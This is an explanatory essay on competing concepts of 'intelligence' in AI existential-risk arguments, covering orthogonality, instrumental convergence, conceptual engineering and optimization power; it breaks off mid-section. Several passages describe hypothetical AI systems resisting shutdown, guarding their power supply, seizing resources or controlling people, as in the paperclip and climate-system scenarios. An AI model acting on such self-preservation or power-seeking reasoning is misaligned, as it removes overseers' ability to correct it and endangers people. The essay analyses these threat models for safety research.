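# Concepts of intelligence in arguments about AI risk

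## The risk arguments and the word "intelligence"

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to machines that do work for which people use their minds, and to the research that produces them. Some researchers and philosophers argue that sufficiently advanced AI would be an existential risk, meaning that it could drive humanity extinct or wreck civilization beyond recovery. They reason about machines "more intelligent" than people, so the strength of their case depends on what intelligence is, which experts disagree about. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) trace one well-known definition, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wrote in 2007, back to more than 70 others. Some definitions concern success in reaching goals. Psychologists who study test scores mean a different quantity, and in ordinary speech an intelligent person can also see that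 a goal is foolish. A premise about intelligence can therefore be obvious in one of these senses but doubtful in another.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The usual starting point is a passage by the statistician I. J. Good, whose paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Good argued that, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that people would never need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it. He favored building one, and his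 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on doing so early.

Intelligence in this passage means performance across a list of activities, compared with the best human at each. If the list includes machine design, an ultraintelligent machine is by definition better than people at designing machines. The explosion does not follow from the definition alone. It requires "better machines" to mean machines that are better at designing machines, since an engineer can keep improving turbines or chips without ever producing a better engineer. Each generation must also improve on the last by enough to keep the process going. Good's definition sets a threshold but provides no scale for measuring the later steps above it. The philosopher David Chalmers addressed this gap in 2010 when he restated the argument premise by premise.

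### Superintelligence and its goals

Most writers now use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word, "superintelligence". Bostrom's 2014 book of that name, which Müller and Cannon quote, defines it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all ...". The definition doesn't specify how the intellect works or whether it is conscious. Bostrom's older definition, which the computer scientist Mitchell (2019) quotes in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, was more specific about the domains. It requires a superintelligence to be much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including "general wisdom and social skills". Taken literally, that wording raises the question of whether a machine that destroyed everything people care about would have surpassed them in wisdom.

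What such an intellect would do depends on its goals, and Bostrom distinguishes two kinds. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. In Bostrom's example, hardly anyone wants to file a tax return for its own sake; people file to avoid trouble that would interfere with other things they want.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states the orthogonality thesis, according to which an agent's intelligence and its final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". On a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, more or less every point would correspond to a possible agent. For example, a highly intelligent machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or it could want as many paperclips as possible. There are a few exceptions. A very simple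 system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent machine that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns what is possible in principle, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not make it easy to give a superintelligence a goal of one's choosing.

Bostrom defines intelligence here as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He deliberately avoids the word "rationality", and an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows why. Parfit imagined a man who cares about future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, and who would accept agony next Tuesday to escape a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, and says only that the man could still be intelligent, since he may be very good at planning for his strange preferences.

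If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to whatever goals are given, the orthogonality thesis is close to true by definition, because skill at finding means does not settle which ends to seek. It remains a factual question whether anything in the making of a highly capable mind would also shape its goals. The thesis is far more contentious if "intelligence" means reflective intelligence, which includes judging and revising one's own final goals, because an agent that judges goals well might be expected to abandon a goal such as making paperclips.

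### Why different goals lead to similar behavior

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis offers a way to predict some of a superintelligence's behavior even if it could want almost anything. It holds that certain instrumental goals improve an agent's chances across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is the clearest example, because an agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, even if it places no value on its own existence. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural-network methods behind current AI, explained the idea in lay terms to The Hub, a Canadian outlet, in June 2023. He said that self-preservation is a useful subgoal for almost any goal, and that an agent that means to survive may then find reasons to control its surroundings, including the people in them.

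An agent also has reason to keep its final goals, since it will do less to achieve them if it stops having them. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who rejects Bostrom's conclusion, adds self-improvement and the acquisition of resources in her summary of the thesis for Quanta Magazine, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*. The paperclip machine can come into conflict with people without being hostile to them, because it needs metal and energy that they are using. Bostrom describes a tendency with exceptions. For instance, an agent might change its final goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain.

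For this step, an agent needs more than skill at its assigned task. It has to recognize that it has an off switch, that people can reach the switch, and that it depends on a supply of electricity. As Müller and Cannon observe, a chess program can beat every human player without any information about the world beyond the board. Such a program will never try to protect its power supply. "Intelligence" must therefore mean instrumental intelligence combined with broad knowledge of the world, including the agent's own place in it.

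### The standard argument

Müller and Cannon reconstruct what they call the standard argument for existential risk from AI as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

The first premise is the control premise, which Müller and Cannon call the "singularity claim", after a common name for the moment superintelligence arrives. The second is a short form of the orthogonality thesis. It counters the reassuring thought that anything so intelligent would also be good.

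The orthogonality thesis is only the claim that a superintelligence with terrible goals is possible, which is not enough to establish a significant risk. A defender of the risk argument also has to show what goals real machines are likely to have. Instrumental convergence is part of that case, because even a machine with a harmless-looking goal can end up competing with people for resources. The rest has to come from evidence about how developers build their systems and how well they can choose the systems' goals.

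In the control premise, "intelligence" must refer to whatever makes a machine hard to control. A machine that surpassed every living mathematician but could do nothing else would be easy to unplug. A dangerous machine can foresee what people will try, and can plan around them or talk them out of it. In the orthogonality thesis, "intelligence" refers to skill at finding means to a goal. The conclusion follows only if a single property fits both descriptions, so that a machine people cannot control could also have any goal.

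An argument that fails this requirement commits the fallacy of equivocation, because it uses one word in two senses and the conclusion does not follow. For example, someone might argue that a free press takes no orders from the government, that the newspaper commuters pick up at the station without paying is free, and that it therefore takes no orders from the government. Each premise is true in its own sense of "free", but the conclusion may be false. One way to repair the argument is to use the word in a single sense throughout and check whether both premises still hold, which here they do not. The other is to show that the two senses go together in fact, for instance that newspapers that charge nothing are always independent.

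Müller and Cannon argue that the standard argument equivocates on "intelligence", because its control premise requires general intelligence like that of humans, while orthogonality holds only for instrumental intelligence. A defender can try to show that both premises hold for the same kind of intelligence, whether instrumental or general. The definition of superintelligence does not settle whether either attempt will succeed, since "virtually all domains of interest" may or may not include reflection on what is worth wanting.

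### Mitchell against Russell

This ambiguity came up in a public disagreement between two computer scientists. In 2019, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, asked newspaper readers to imagine a superintelligent climate-control system that is told to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to do so by reducing the human population to zero. Russell warned that if people give a machine the wrong objective and it is more intelligent than they are, they lose. Mitchell replied the same year that no generally intelligent machine would behave like that, because its pursuit of an objective would be restrained by common sense, values and social judgment, "without which general intelligence cannot exist".

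In February 2021, on the Canadian Munk Debates podcast *Be it resolved*, Mitchell and Russell debated whether the quest for "true AI" is among the great existential risks of the time. Mitchell argued that a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe for some simple task would lack common sense that ordinary people have, so it would be a mistake to call it superhumanly intelligent. Russell answered with orthogonality, the idea that a powerful system could pursue goals that are good or bad for people, and said it is very hard to write down what people mean by "good" as one fixed objective. According to the Computing Community Consortium, an American research body on whose council Mitchell sat, Russell also compared such machines to King Midas, whose food and family turned to gold because he got exactly what he had asked for.

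Russell's own definition explains much of the disagreement. He calls an entity intelligent, roughly, if it chooses actions that it can expect to achieve its objectives, given what it has perceived. The energy-burning machine easily meets that standard but fails Mitchell's. If Mitchell's denial that the machine is intelligent is purely a point about usage, it doesn't reduce the danger, because the machine would act the same way under either definition.

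Mitchell also makes a factual claim, which is the stronger part of her case. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she argues that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a "pure rationality" separable from the emotions and cultural biases that shape people's thinking and objectives. She sees human intelligence as a tightly integrated system. If machine intelligence has to be integrated in the same way, a machine able to outwit humanity would have acquired values and social judgment as it developed that ability, and its goals would have grown out of its life among people rather than being given to it as an instruction. That would be a good reason to doubt the standard argument.

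The evidence for this view comes from humans, though, and Bostrom's opening point in 2012 was that human minds form a small, tight cluster among the minds that could exist. Mitchell conceded in 2019 that she could not prove her view. "Common sense" is also ambiguous here, since it can mean knowing what people want or caring about it, and a good con artist can know what people want without caring. Mitchell also argued that true AI was far off. Progress since then has weakened that argument but has no bearing on what intelligence includes.

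When the Munk Debates returned to the subject with different speakers in June 2023, the meaning of "intelligence" still varied between them. In an interview with The Hub before the event, the physicist Max Tegmark invoked the old idea that intelligence gives power, so people could lose power to much smarter entities. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, told the same interviewer that the smartest people are generally not the ones who want to lead. Tegmark was talking about the capacity to prevail, while LeCun was talking about the kind of cleverness that differs from person to person. LeCun's remark supports orthogonality, since it separates how clever someone is from what that person wants. It does not answer the instrumental convergence argument, which holds that a machine would have reasons to seek control even if it had no desire to dominate.

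### A word in official use

In September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered every US executive department and agency to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still using the old term in December. The companies that build the most advanced systems define "superintelligence" in several ways, but typically mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The order applies the word to software that agencies already run. A law restricting "superintelligence" could therefore cover every AI product on the market, or perhaps nothing that exists yet, depending on which meaning a court adopted.

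## How to judge and improve a concept

People use "intelligence" in several ways, and dictionaries record those uses without settling which one the risk arguments need. Anyone who rests an argument on the word therefore has to choose a meaning and give reasons for the choice. Philosophers call this kind of work conceptual engineering. Rudolf Carnap's explication replaces a vague concept with a more exact one. David Chalmers's method of elimination tests whether a dispute is only about a word, and Sally Haslanger's ameliorative inquiry starts from what a concept is for.

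### Explication

Carnap, a German-born philosopher of science, gave his fullest account of explication in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He began by clarifying the old concept with examples and informal explanations, so that people know which use of the word is at issue. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, is the logician Alfred Tarski's exact account of truth, which deals with "true" as it occurs in "true sentence" and leaves "true friend" aside. The next step is to introduce a new concept, with explicit rules for its use, that takes over the old one's work where precision matters. Carnap judged the new concept by four criteria:

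- Similarity: people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one, although the two may differ considerably.
- Exactness: the rules for using it are explicit and connect it to other well-understood concepts.
- Fruitfulness: it helps people to state many general truths, such as scientific laws.
- Simplicity: it is as simple as the other three criteria permit.

Carnap's own example is "fish". The everyday word once covered whales as well as herring, and it worked well for fishmongers. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that Carnap called "piscis". *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun 2015) glosses this, for simplicity, as "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate". The new concept was less similar to the everyday one, because it excluded whales, which had been a clear case of fish. But it allowed zoologists to generalize more, because whales have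 lungs and warm blood and had been an exception to much of what was true of the rest.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* opens with a similar case. New discoveries had left astronomers unsure which objects to call planets, so in 2006 the International Astronomical Union decided that a planet must orbit the Sun, have enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighborhood of its orbit. This definition excluded Pluto but kept the other eight planets.

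Carnap thought an explication could be more or less satisfactory, but not right or wrong, because the old concept is too vague for anyone to check the new one against it exactly. He also thought a concept needed more than exactness. He admired the progress from "warm" to "warmer than" to degrees on a thermometer because temperature in degrees appears in many physical laws. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) quotes Carnap on psychologists who defined a quantity by an exact description of tests, found no laws connecting it with anything else, and finally discarded it. A precise score on a test of machine intelligence could be discarded for the same reason.

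### One word for two concepts

Carnap needed the method for his work on "probability", a word with many rival definitions. As Chen recounts, most scholars attacked one another's definitions, while Carnap asked what each of them had been trying to define. He found two different things: the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, and how often something happens in a long series of cases. People who thought they were offering rival accounts of the same thing were often describing different things. A detective who says that the butler is probably guilty is talking about evidence, since this murder happened only once. An insurer who puts the probability of a house fire at one in 3,000 a year is talking about frequency. Carnap named the two concepts probability₁ and probability₂ and held that no broader concept covers both.

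He found a similar double meaning in "confirms", which shows how an ambiguous word can ruin an argument. In 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel had observed that several plausible principles about confirmation together lead to the absurd result that every statement confirms every other. For example, learning that it is raining in Oslo supports the claim "it is raining in Oslo and the moon is made of cheese", because it establishes half of that claim. If whatever supports a claim also supports anything that follows from it, then rain in Oslo supports the claim that the moon is made of cheese.

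Carnap's solution was to separate two senses of "confirms", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in terms of probability. P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis H, and P(H | E) is its probability given the evidence E.

- E confirms H incrementally if it makes H more probable than before: P(H | E) > P(H).
- E confirms H absolutely if it makes H probable enough to pass some threshold, for instance P(H | E) > 0.9.

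The step from rain to the combined claim about rain and cheese is correct if "confirms" means incremental confirmation. If rain has a probability of one half, the cheese moon has a probability of one in a million, and the two are unrelated, the news from Oslo doubles the probability of the combined claim from one in two million to one in a million. The principle about what follows from a claim is correct if "confirms" means absolute confirmation, since anything that follows from a probable claim is at least as probable as that claim. But the combined claim is still improbable, so the principle does not apply to it. No single sense of "confirms" makes both steps correct. Müller and Cannon claim that the standard argument has the same fault in its use of "intelligence".

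### The method of elimination

People can also get stuck in an argument because they use the same word differently. Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* begins with a story from the philosopher William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, always keeping the tree between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing behind it. Once people have separated these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

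Most disputes are harder to sort out, because people often cannot define the words they are arguing about. Chalmers's method doesn't require them to:

1. Bar the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the parties still disagree about, and that forms part of the original dispute. Agreement on that sentence, either way, should lead reasonable people to agree on the original one.
3. If there is such a sentence, argue about that. If there is none, the dispute was probably only about the word.

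If the new sentence contains another doubtful word, the parties can bar that word too and try again. The method has one known exception, which Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. If a language's only moral word were "good", people barred from using it could not express even a real moral disagreement. Chalmers thinks that in a language as rich as English this happens only with a few especially basic concepts.

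When a dispute takes the form "What is X?", Chalmers recommends using subscripts to distinguish the meanings of X. Suppose one philosopher says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. These become freedom₁ and freedom₂. The two philosophers may then find that they disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, which is a clearer question. If they agree about everything that freedom₁ and freedom₂ make possible, they were disagreeing only about which one to call "freedom".

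To apply this procedure to Mitchell and Russell's dispute, let intelligence₁ be skill at choosing actions that achieve one's objectives, and intelligence₂ the same skill combined with common sense, values and social judgment. Both could accept that the energy-burning machine from their debate would have intelligence₁ and lack intelligence₂. They would still disagree about whether any machine could acquire enough intelligence₁ to defeat humanity without also acquiring intelligence₂. That is a question about how minds develop, and evidence could bear on it. Some writers go further and propose dropping "intelligence" from the risk argument.

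Sometimes people cannot put a word aside. Chalmers points out that the meaning of "murder" or "marriage" can change someone's life when a law depends on it, and that calling an act "torture" affects how a community sees the act, whatever distinctions philosophers draw.

### Two attempts to explicate intelligence

Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, and Chen each put definitions of intelligence through Carnap's four criteria, and they arrived at different winners.

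Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its surroundings when it has "insufficient knowledge and resources" for the problems it faces. Such a system has limited speed and memory. New tasks can arrive at any moment and on any subject, and a correct answer may be worthless if it comes too late. A program that sorts names into alphabetical order is not intelligent by this standard, however fast it is, because it follows a procedure its programmers already know is correct. A traveler trying to find her way through an unfamiliar city before the last train leaves is using intelligence even if she guesses wrong and misses it, because Wang counts her attempt to adapt based on past experience.

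Joseph Chen of the University of Tokyo wanted a definition that would allow fair comparisons between people and AI agents. He examined six candidates: scores on IQ tests, solving complex problems, maximizing rewards, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently, and predicting. Prediction did best, but under that definition a weather-forecasting system would count as intelligent. Chen therefore defined intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". In one of his examples, two people foresee a good olive harvest. One cuts down on olive oil until the price drops, while the other reserves olive presses early and makes a fortune renting them out. Their predictions are equally accurate, but the second person is more intelligent in Chen's sense.

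Wang and Chen disagree mainly because they want a definition for different purposes, so they mean different things by "fruitful". Wang wants to build intelligent machines, so he calls a definition fruitful if it guides design by showing which features of the human mind engineers have to reproduce and which they can ignore. Chen wants to compare existing minds, so he asks whether researchers can feasibly test for the property, and whether success on the test correlates with success outside it. Adaptation does badly by Chen's standard, because nobody can test a subject in every environment it might have to adapt to.

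Chen also objects that adaptation covers too much, since viruses that infect several species would count as intelligent, and so would tardigrades, tiny animals that survive freezing. This objection does not work against Wang, who restricts intelligence to changes that a single system makes during its lifetime as a result of its own experience. He explicitly excludes adaptation by evolution, which is how tardigrades became so hardy. Chen discusses Wang's definition together with several others that rely on adaptation, and the concept he rejects is broader than Wang's.

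Two people who read the criteria in the same way could still choose different definitions. Wang admits that the criteria conflict and that researchers decide "subjectively" how much weight to give each. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, his critics suggest giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which they think would bring the definition closer to how people talk about animals and human experts. A researcher who cared less about ordinary speech would have little reason to make that change.

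Neither winner is an obvious choice for reasoning about risk. Chen concludes that the AI agents businesses now widely use are not intelligent, because they make predictions only in response to an input and have no interests of their own. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with agents that plan long tasks and revise their plans as results come in. Even if it were correct, it would be of little use to a safety researcher, because an agent that damages a company's computers does the same damage whether or not it benefits.

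Wang's definition raises a different difficulty. He observes that superintelligence makes sense only on some definitions of intelligence. If intelligence means how many problems a system can solve, machines can overtake people, because machines can solve more and more problems while the number people can solve stays roughly the same. If intelligence means following certain principles of thought, as Wang believes, a machine may follow them with more speed and memory than any person, but there is no higher kind of intelligence for it to reach. Such a machine could still be very dangerous, so a definition that makes superintelligence impossible is no reason for comfort.

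### Ameliorative inquiry

Because so much depends on the purpose of a definition, it helps to state that purpose before comparing definitions. Ameliorative inquiry means working out which purposes a concept ought to serve and then revising it to serve them. Haslanger, an American philosopher, developed the method in feminist philosophy, where she and others have used it to revise concepts of social categories such as gender. Explication can also have a practical aim, but Carnap's criteria concern how well a concept works in a theory, whereas people doing ameliorative inquiry may consider how it affects people's lives.

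Haslanger also distinguishes the manifest concept, which people believe they are applying, from the operative concept, which governs what they do. A chess club may say it is open to anyone who enjoys the game but turn away every weak player. Its manifest concept of a suitable member is someone who enjoys chess, while its operative concept is someone who plays it well.

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) applies this method to the term "AI safety". Many researchers would agree that AI safety means preventing or reducing harm from AI systems. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that, in practice, some of them treat the field as concerned only or mainly with catastrophes that future systems might cause, and others treat it as a branch of safety engineering. Work on biased algorithms or invasions of privacy is then treated as marginal, although it aims to reduce harm from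 AI.

The two philosophers say a concept of AI safety should explain why the field's typical research projects belong together and help reduce the harm that AI systems do. They compare a broad concept with two narrower ones. Limiting the field to future catastrophes would arbitrarily exclude much of its typical work, such as experiments on making today's models resist attack. Limiting it to engineering would exclude theoretical work, such as research on whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power. To judge which concept would best help reduce harm, they imagine three research communities, each organized around one of the concepts. They conclude that the community with the broad concept, which judges every project by how much harm it could prevent, would do best. They therefore favor that concept, and add that such a community would still prioritize work on catastrophes if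 that work prevents the most harm.

The setup of the comparison for the second purpose largely decides the result, because a community that ranks projects purely by the harm they prevent, and ranks them well, will prevent more harm than one that also follows some other rule. But real communities make mistakes, and a narrower field might keep attention on a danger that a broader one would neglect because it seems remote. Harding and Kirk-Giannini still show readers exactly where to disagree, because they state their purposes and test every candidate against them.

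### Objections to revising concepts

The philosopher Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that introducing an exact scientific concept to solve a philosophical problem about an ordinary one only serves "to change the subject". The objection has some force here. If someone wonders whether a truly intelligent machine would see that making paperclips is pointless, it doesn't answer their question to say that "intelligence" will from now on refer to skill at finding means to a goal.

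Carnap replied that many philosophical problems exist only because ordinary language is vague, and that they disappear or become manageable when people restate them precisely. He also denied that there is a sharp line between ordinary and scientific language, since precision has developed gradually. This answers Strawson when the original question was confused, but the worry about paperclips is not confused, so redefining "intelligence" should not remove it. If the word comes to mean skill at finding means to a goal, people must still ask whether a machine with enough of that skill would also come to judge its goals.

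Strawson's second argument, also reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that showing a new concept to be an improvement requires relating it to the old one, which seems to require an exact grasp of the old one. But anyone with such a grasp would not need a replacement. Carnap's account of the first step suggests an answer. People can agree well enough on what they are talking about by using examples, counterexamples and synonyms, just as zoologists and fishmongers could agree on which animals were in the net.

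Herman Cappelen, a philosopher who has written on conceptual engineering, doubts that anyone controls what words mean. In *Fixing Language* (2018) he argues that a word's meaning depends on its history and on how a whole community uses it, and that nobody fully knows or directs these factors. He thinks people should keep trying to improve their concepts but not expect much success. The slow uptake of President Trump's order on "superintelligence" supports his doubts.

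An argument needs much less control than that. An author can fix what a word means for the length of a paper, and readers can check whether the author keeps to it. A professional body can do the same for a technical field, as astronomers did with "planet". Cappelen's point still matters outside such settings, because readers bring a word's ordinary associations with them. Many people will still take "intelligent" to imply "wise" long after an author has excluded wisdom from the definition, which is a reason to use subscripts or a new word where the difference matters.

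Another worry, specific to ameliorative inquiry, is that if people may choose a concept for its good effects, an advocate of strict regulation could pick a definition that makes AI sound dangerous, and a company could pick one that makes it sound harmless. The choice doesn't change any facts about the machines, and a reader can clarify either side's claims by restating them without the loaded word. The better safeguard is to choose concepts for purposes that both sides share. People who disagree about the danger from AI can all want valid arguments, forecasts that evidence could prove wrong, and warnings about the right systems.

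### Five tests for a concept of intelligence

The following tests adapt Carnap's criteria to those shared purposes. Like his, they are matters of degree and can conflict. Measurement may matter most for forecasting progress but may be unnecessary for checking whether the standard argument is valid.

1. Can the concept keep one sense in every premise? If its meaning shifts between the control premise and the orthogonality thesis, the standard argument equivocates.
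2. Does it leave the question of goals open instead of settling it by definition? Whether very capable machines would have goals that people can live with is a large part of what the two sides dispute, so a definition that guarantees either answer gives one side the victory without evidence.
3. Can researchers measure it on present systems? Forecasters need a record of past progress to extend into the future, and a property that nobody can detect until a dangerous machine exists gives no warning.
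4. Does it track the ability to cause harm or gain control? A concept that ranked an unbeatable chess program above a skilled manipulator would direct safety work at the wrong system.
5. Does it still mean something above the human range? Degrees of temperature make sense far beyond anything a hand could bear to touch, and a claim about superintelligence needs a concept that extends past the best human performance in the same way.

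## Intelligence as optimization power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of the view that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, wanted a concept of intelligence that would apply to any mind, whatever its goals. *Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts from the fact that, whatever the purpose, most arrangements of matter would not serve it. A Toyota Corolla contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and almost none of the other ways to arrange them would make a car. The Corolla's designers found one of the rare arrangements that would, even though better cars are possible. Optimization power measures how small a share of the possible arrangements would achieve the goal.

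### Counting in bits

The calculation requires a list of possible outcomes, the agent's ranking of them, and the outcome it achieved. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the achieved one, divide by the number of all possible outcomes, and take minus the base-2 logarithm:

optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

If some outcomes are likelier than others when no agent is at work, probabilities take the place of the counts.

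Suppose a dial has 1,024 settings and someone turns it to the one she likes best. Only one setting in 1,024 (2¹⁰) is that good, so she has exerted 10 bits of optimization power. Her fourth choice would have been worth 8 bits, because 4 settings in 1,024 are at least that good. Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are good enough. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, only one of which is solved, so solving it is worth about 65 bits. Solving two cubes is worth about 130 bits, because every position of one can occur with every position of the other.

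The scale is not defined in terms of human ability, so it continues past the best human performance in the same units. The task sets the maximum score, which is 65 bits for solving one Rubik's cube.

Yudkowsky wanted the concept mainly to make predictions. Someone playing against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not have predicted its moves but could have predicted that it would win. Similarly, an observer who knows that an agent is powerful and knows roughly what it wants can expect an outcome that the agent ranks near the top, without knowing how the agent will achieve it.

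### Efficiency and range

Someone can become more powerful without becoming more intelligent. Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example in *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”* (2011). If Bill Gates gave him ten billion dollars, he could achieve far more of his goals, but few people would say he was more intelligent.

Yudkowsky's full definition of intelligence, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), is "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Efficient" means that using more resources lowers the score. "Cross-domain" excludes optimizers that specialize in one domain. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's work, while a person who has watched both could build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Yudkowsky gave no formula for the range of domains, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure accounts for range by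 scoring an agent in many environments.

Muehlhauser expresses efficiency as optimization power divided by the resources used. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this division makes little sense, and recommended asking how a system's output changes with each of its inputs. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky conceded that dividing by total resources was "handwaving". He compared a mind that achieves 40 bits using a trillion computing steps with one that achieves 80 bits using two trillion. The ratios are equal, but the second mind is probably much better designed, since its target is about a trillion times smaller. He thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs of minds can't be ranked. A participant in a 2012 discussion, *How to measure optimisation power*,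 argued that the original measure already includes costs such as computing time and memory, because an agent that wastes them will usually end up with a worse outcome.

Forecasters need to consider efficiency to tell whether a system improved through better design or just more hardware. Efficiency matters less to the people a machine might harm, because an inefficient machine with a large data center could do as much damage as an efficient one. Yudkowsky wrote in *Optimization* that the idea of a powerful optimization process is "necessary and sufficient" for discussing AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale.

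### What counts as an optimizing system

The formula gives a score to anything that has a result, provided someone supplies a ranking. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) offers a way to tell which systems are optimizing. An optimizing system tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, toward a much smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way.

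Flint's test for an optimizing system is whether it would still have reached its result after a disturbance, whereas Yudkowsky looks at how improbable the result is. One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it will still arrive at 1.41421. A building site with its workers is also an optimizing system, because if a wall disappears overnight, the workers put up another. Billiard balls in motion are not, since moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A bottle with a cap on it is not an optimizing system either, because the cap keeps water in but nothing brings spilled water back.

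Four hard cases show how these ideas differ:

- **A thermostat.** Suppose an unheated room is equally likely to be at any of 32 temperatures, and the thermostat holds it at one of them. That is 5 bits. The room and its thermostat also meet Flint's definition, because the temperature recovers after someone opens a window. But the thermostat controls only one quantity, so it has almost no intelligence in Yudkowsky's full sense.
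- **Natural selection.** It has produced butterflies and human brains, so its optimization power is enormous. Yudkowsky still considers it stupid by human standards, because it took billions of years and a planet full of organisms. It also has no consistent ranking in some cases, such as when one gene variant displaces a second, the second displaces a third, and the third displaces the first.
- **A river reaching the sea.** The sea is a small target compared with all the places the water could have gone, so a naive count gives the river a respectable score. Yudkowsky avoids this result by requiring that no better description do without goals, and "water flows downhill" is a better description. Flint accepts a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as a weak optimizing system, and a river seems to qualify on the same grounds, since water can often find a way around an obstacle.
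- **A lookup table.** A table listing the best move for every position in checkers would score as many bits as a player who worked out each move. Yudkowsky considered a program that plays provably perfect checkers to be the most powerful optimizer possible for that game, though perhaps not the most efficient. A table would need vast storage and would be useless for anything else, so it would not be very intelligent. Its opponents still couldn't beat it.

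In Flint's account, robustness comes in degrees, which explains why people hesitate over the river and the thermostat. If a barrier stops a ball from rolling to the bottom of a valley, a robot whose goal is to get it there can lift it over. The valley, ball and robot together can therefore overcome more disturbances than the valley and ball alone.

### Baselines and ways of counting

A score in bits depends on what the achieved outcome is compared with. In his original posts, Yudkowsky compares it with a random selection from the possible outcomes. The summary that accompanied a 2012 rerun of *Measuring Optimization Power* instead uses the probability that the agent's goals would have come about without the agent. These baselines can give very different scores. Suppose a gardener wants a green lawn in a place where rain alone keeps the grass green in half of all summers. Her success scores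 one bit compared with what would happen if she did nothing. It scores vastly more compared with a random arrangement of the atoms in her garden, but most of those bits are due to the grass rather than to her.

A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* raised the case of an AI whose only goal is that a particular coin not land heads on its next flip. The AI can score only about one bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a shell of solar collectors around the sun to power an endless effort to make sure the coin is gone. The measure counts only differences the agent cares about, so it leaves out side effects. This is a serious defect for safety work, because in the paperclip story human extinction is a side effect.

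The answer also depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Someone who lists only "solved" and "unsolved" as the possible states of a Rubik's cube, and treats them as equally likely, will get one bit instead of 65. Continuous quantities have no natural units to count. Suppose a carpenter wants as small a square panel as possible, panels come in every size up to two meters a side, and she gets one measuring one meter a side. Half the range of lengths is at least as good, which makes one bit. But her panel has an area of one square meter out of a possible four, so by area only a quarter of the range is at least as good, which makes two bits.

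Even with an agreed list of outcomes, a small target may be easy to hit. A commenter named Toby gave the example of a program that must output ten million binary digits, all of them the same. Only two of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible outputs qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, although a beginner could write the program in a minute. Producing a pleasant song as a file of the same length scores fewer bits, because many songs are pleasant, but it is much harder. Yudkowsky answered that difficulty depends on who is searching, and that a mind that found songs easy might struggle with the repeated digits. Shane Legg had already objected, in the comments on *Optimization*, that a very simple program on modest hardware could get a huge score on many problems without being a powerful mind "in any reasonable sense". Legg's point is a good reason not to compare bits across different kinds of task.

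Luck can also produce a high score. A person who wins a lottery at odds of one in 14 million gets nearly 24 bits. Another reader proposed averaging over all the results the agent could be expected to produce, but an agent choosing at random among a great many outcomes, with no ties in its ranking, would still average about 1.4 bits.

### Working out what an agent wants

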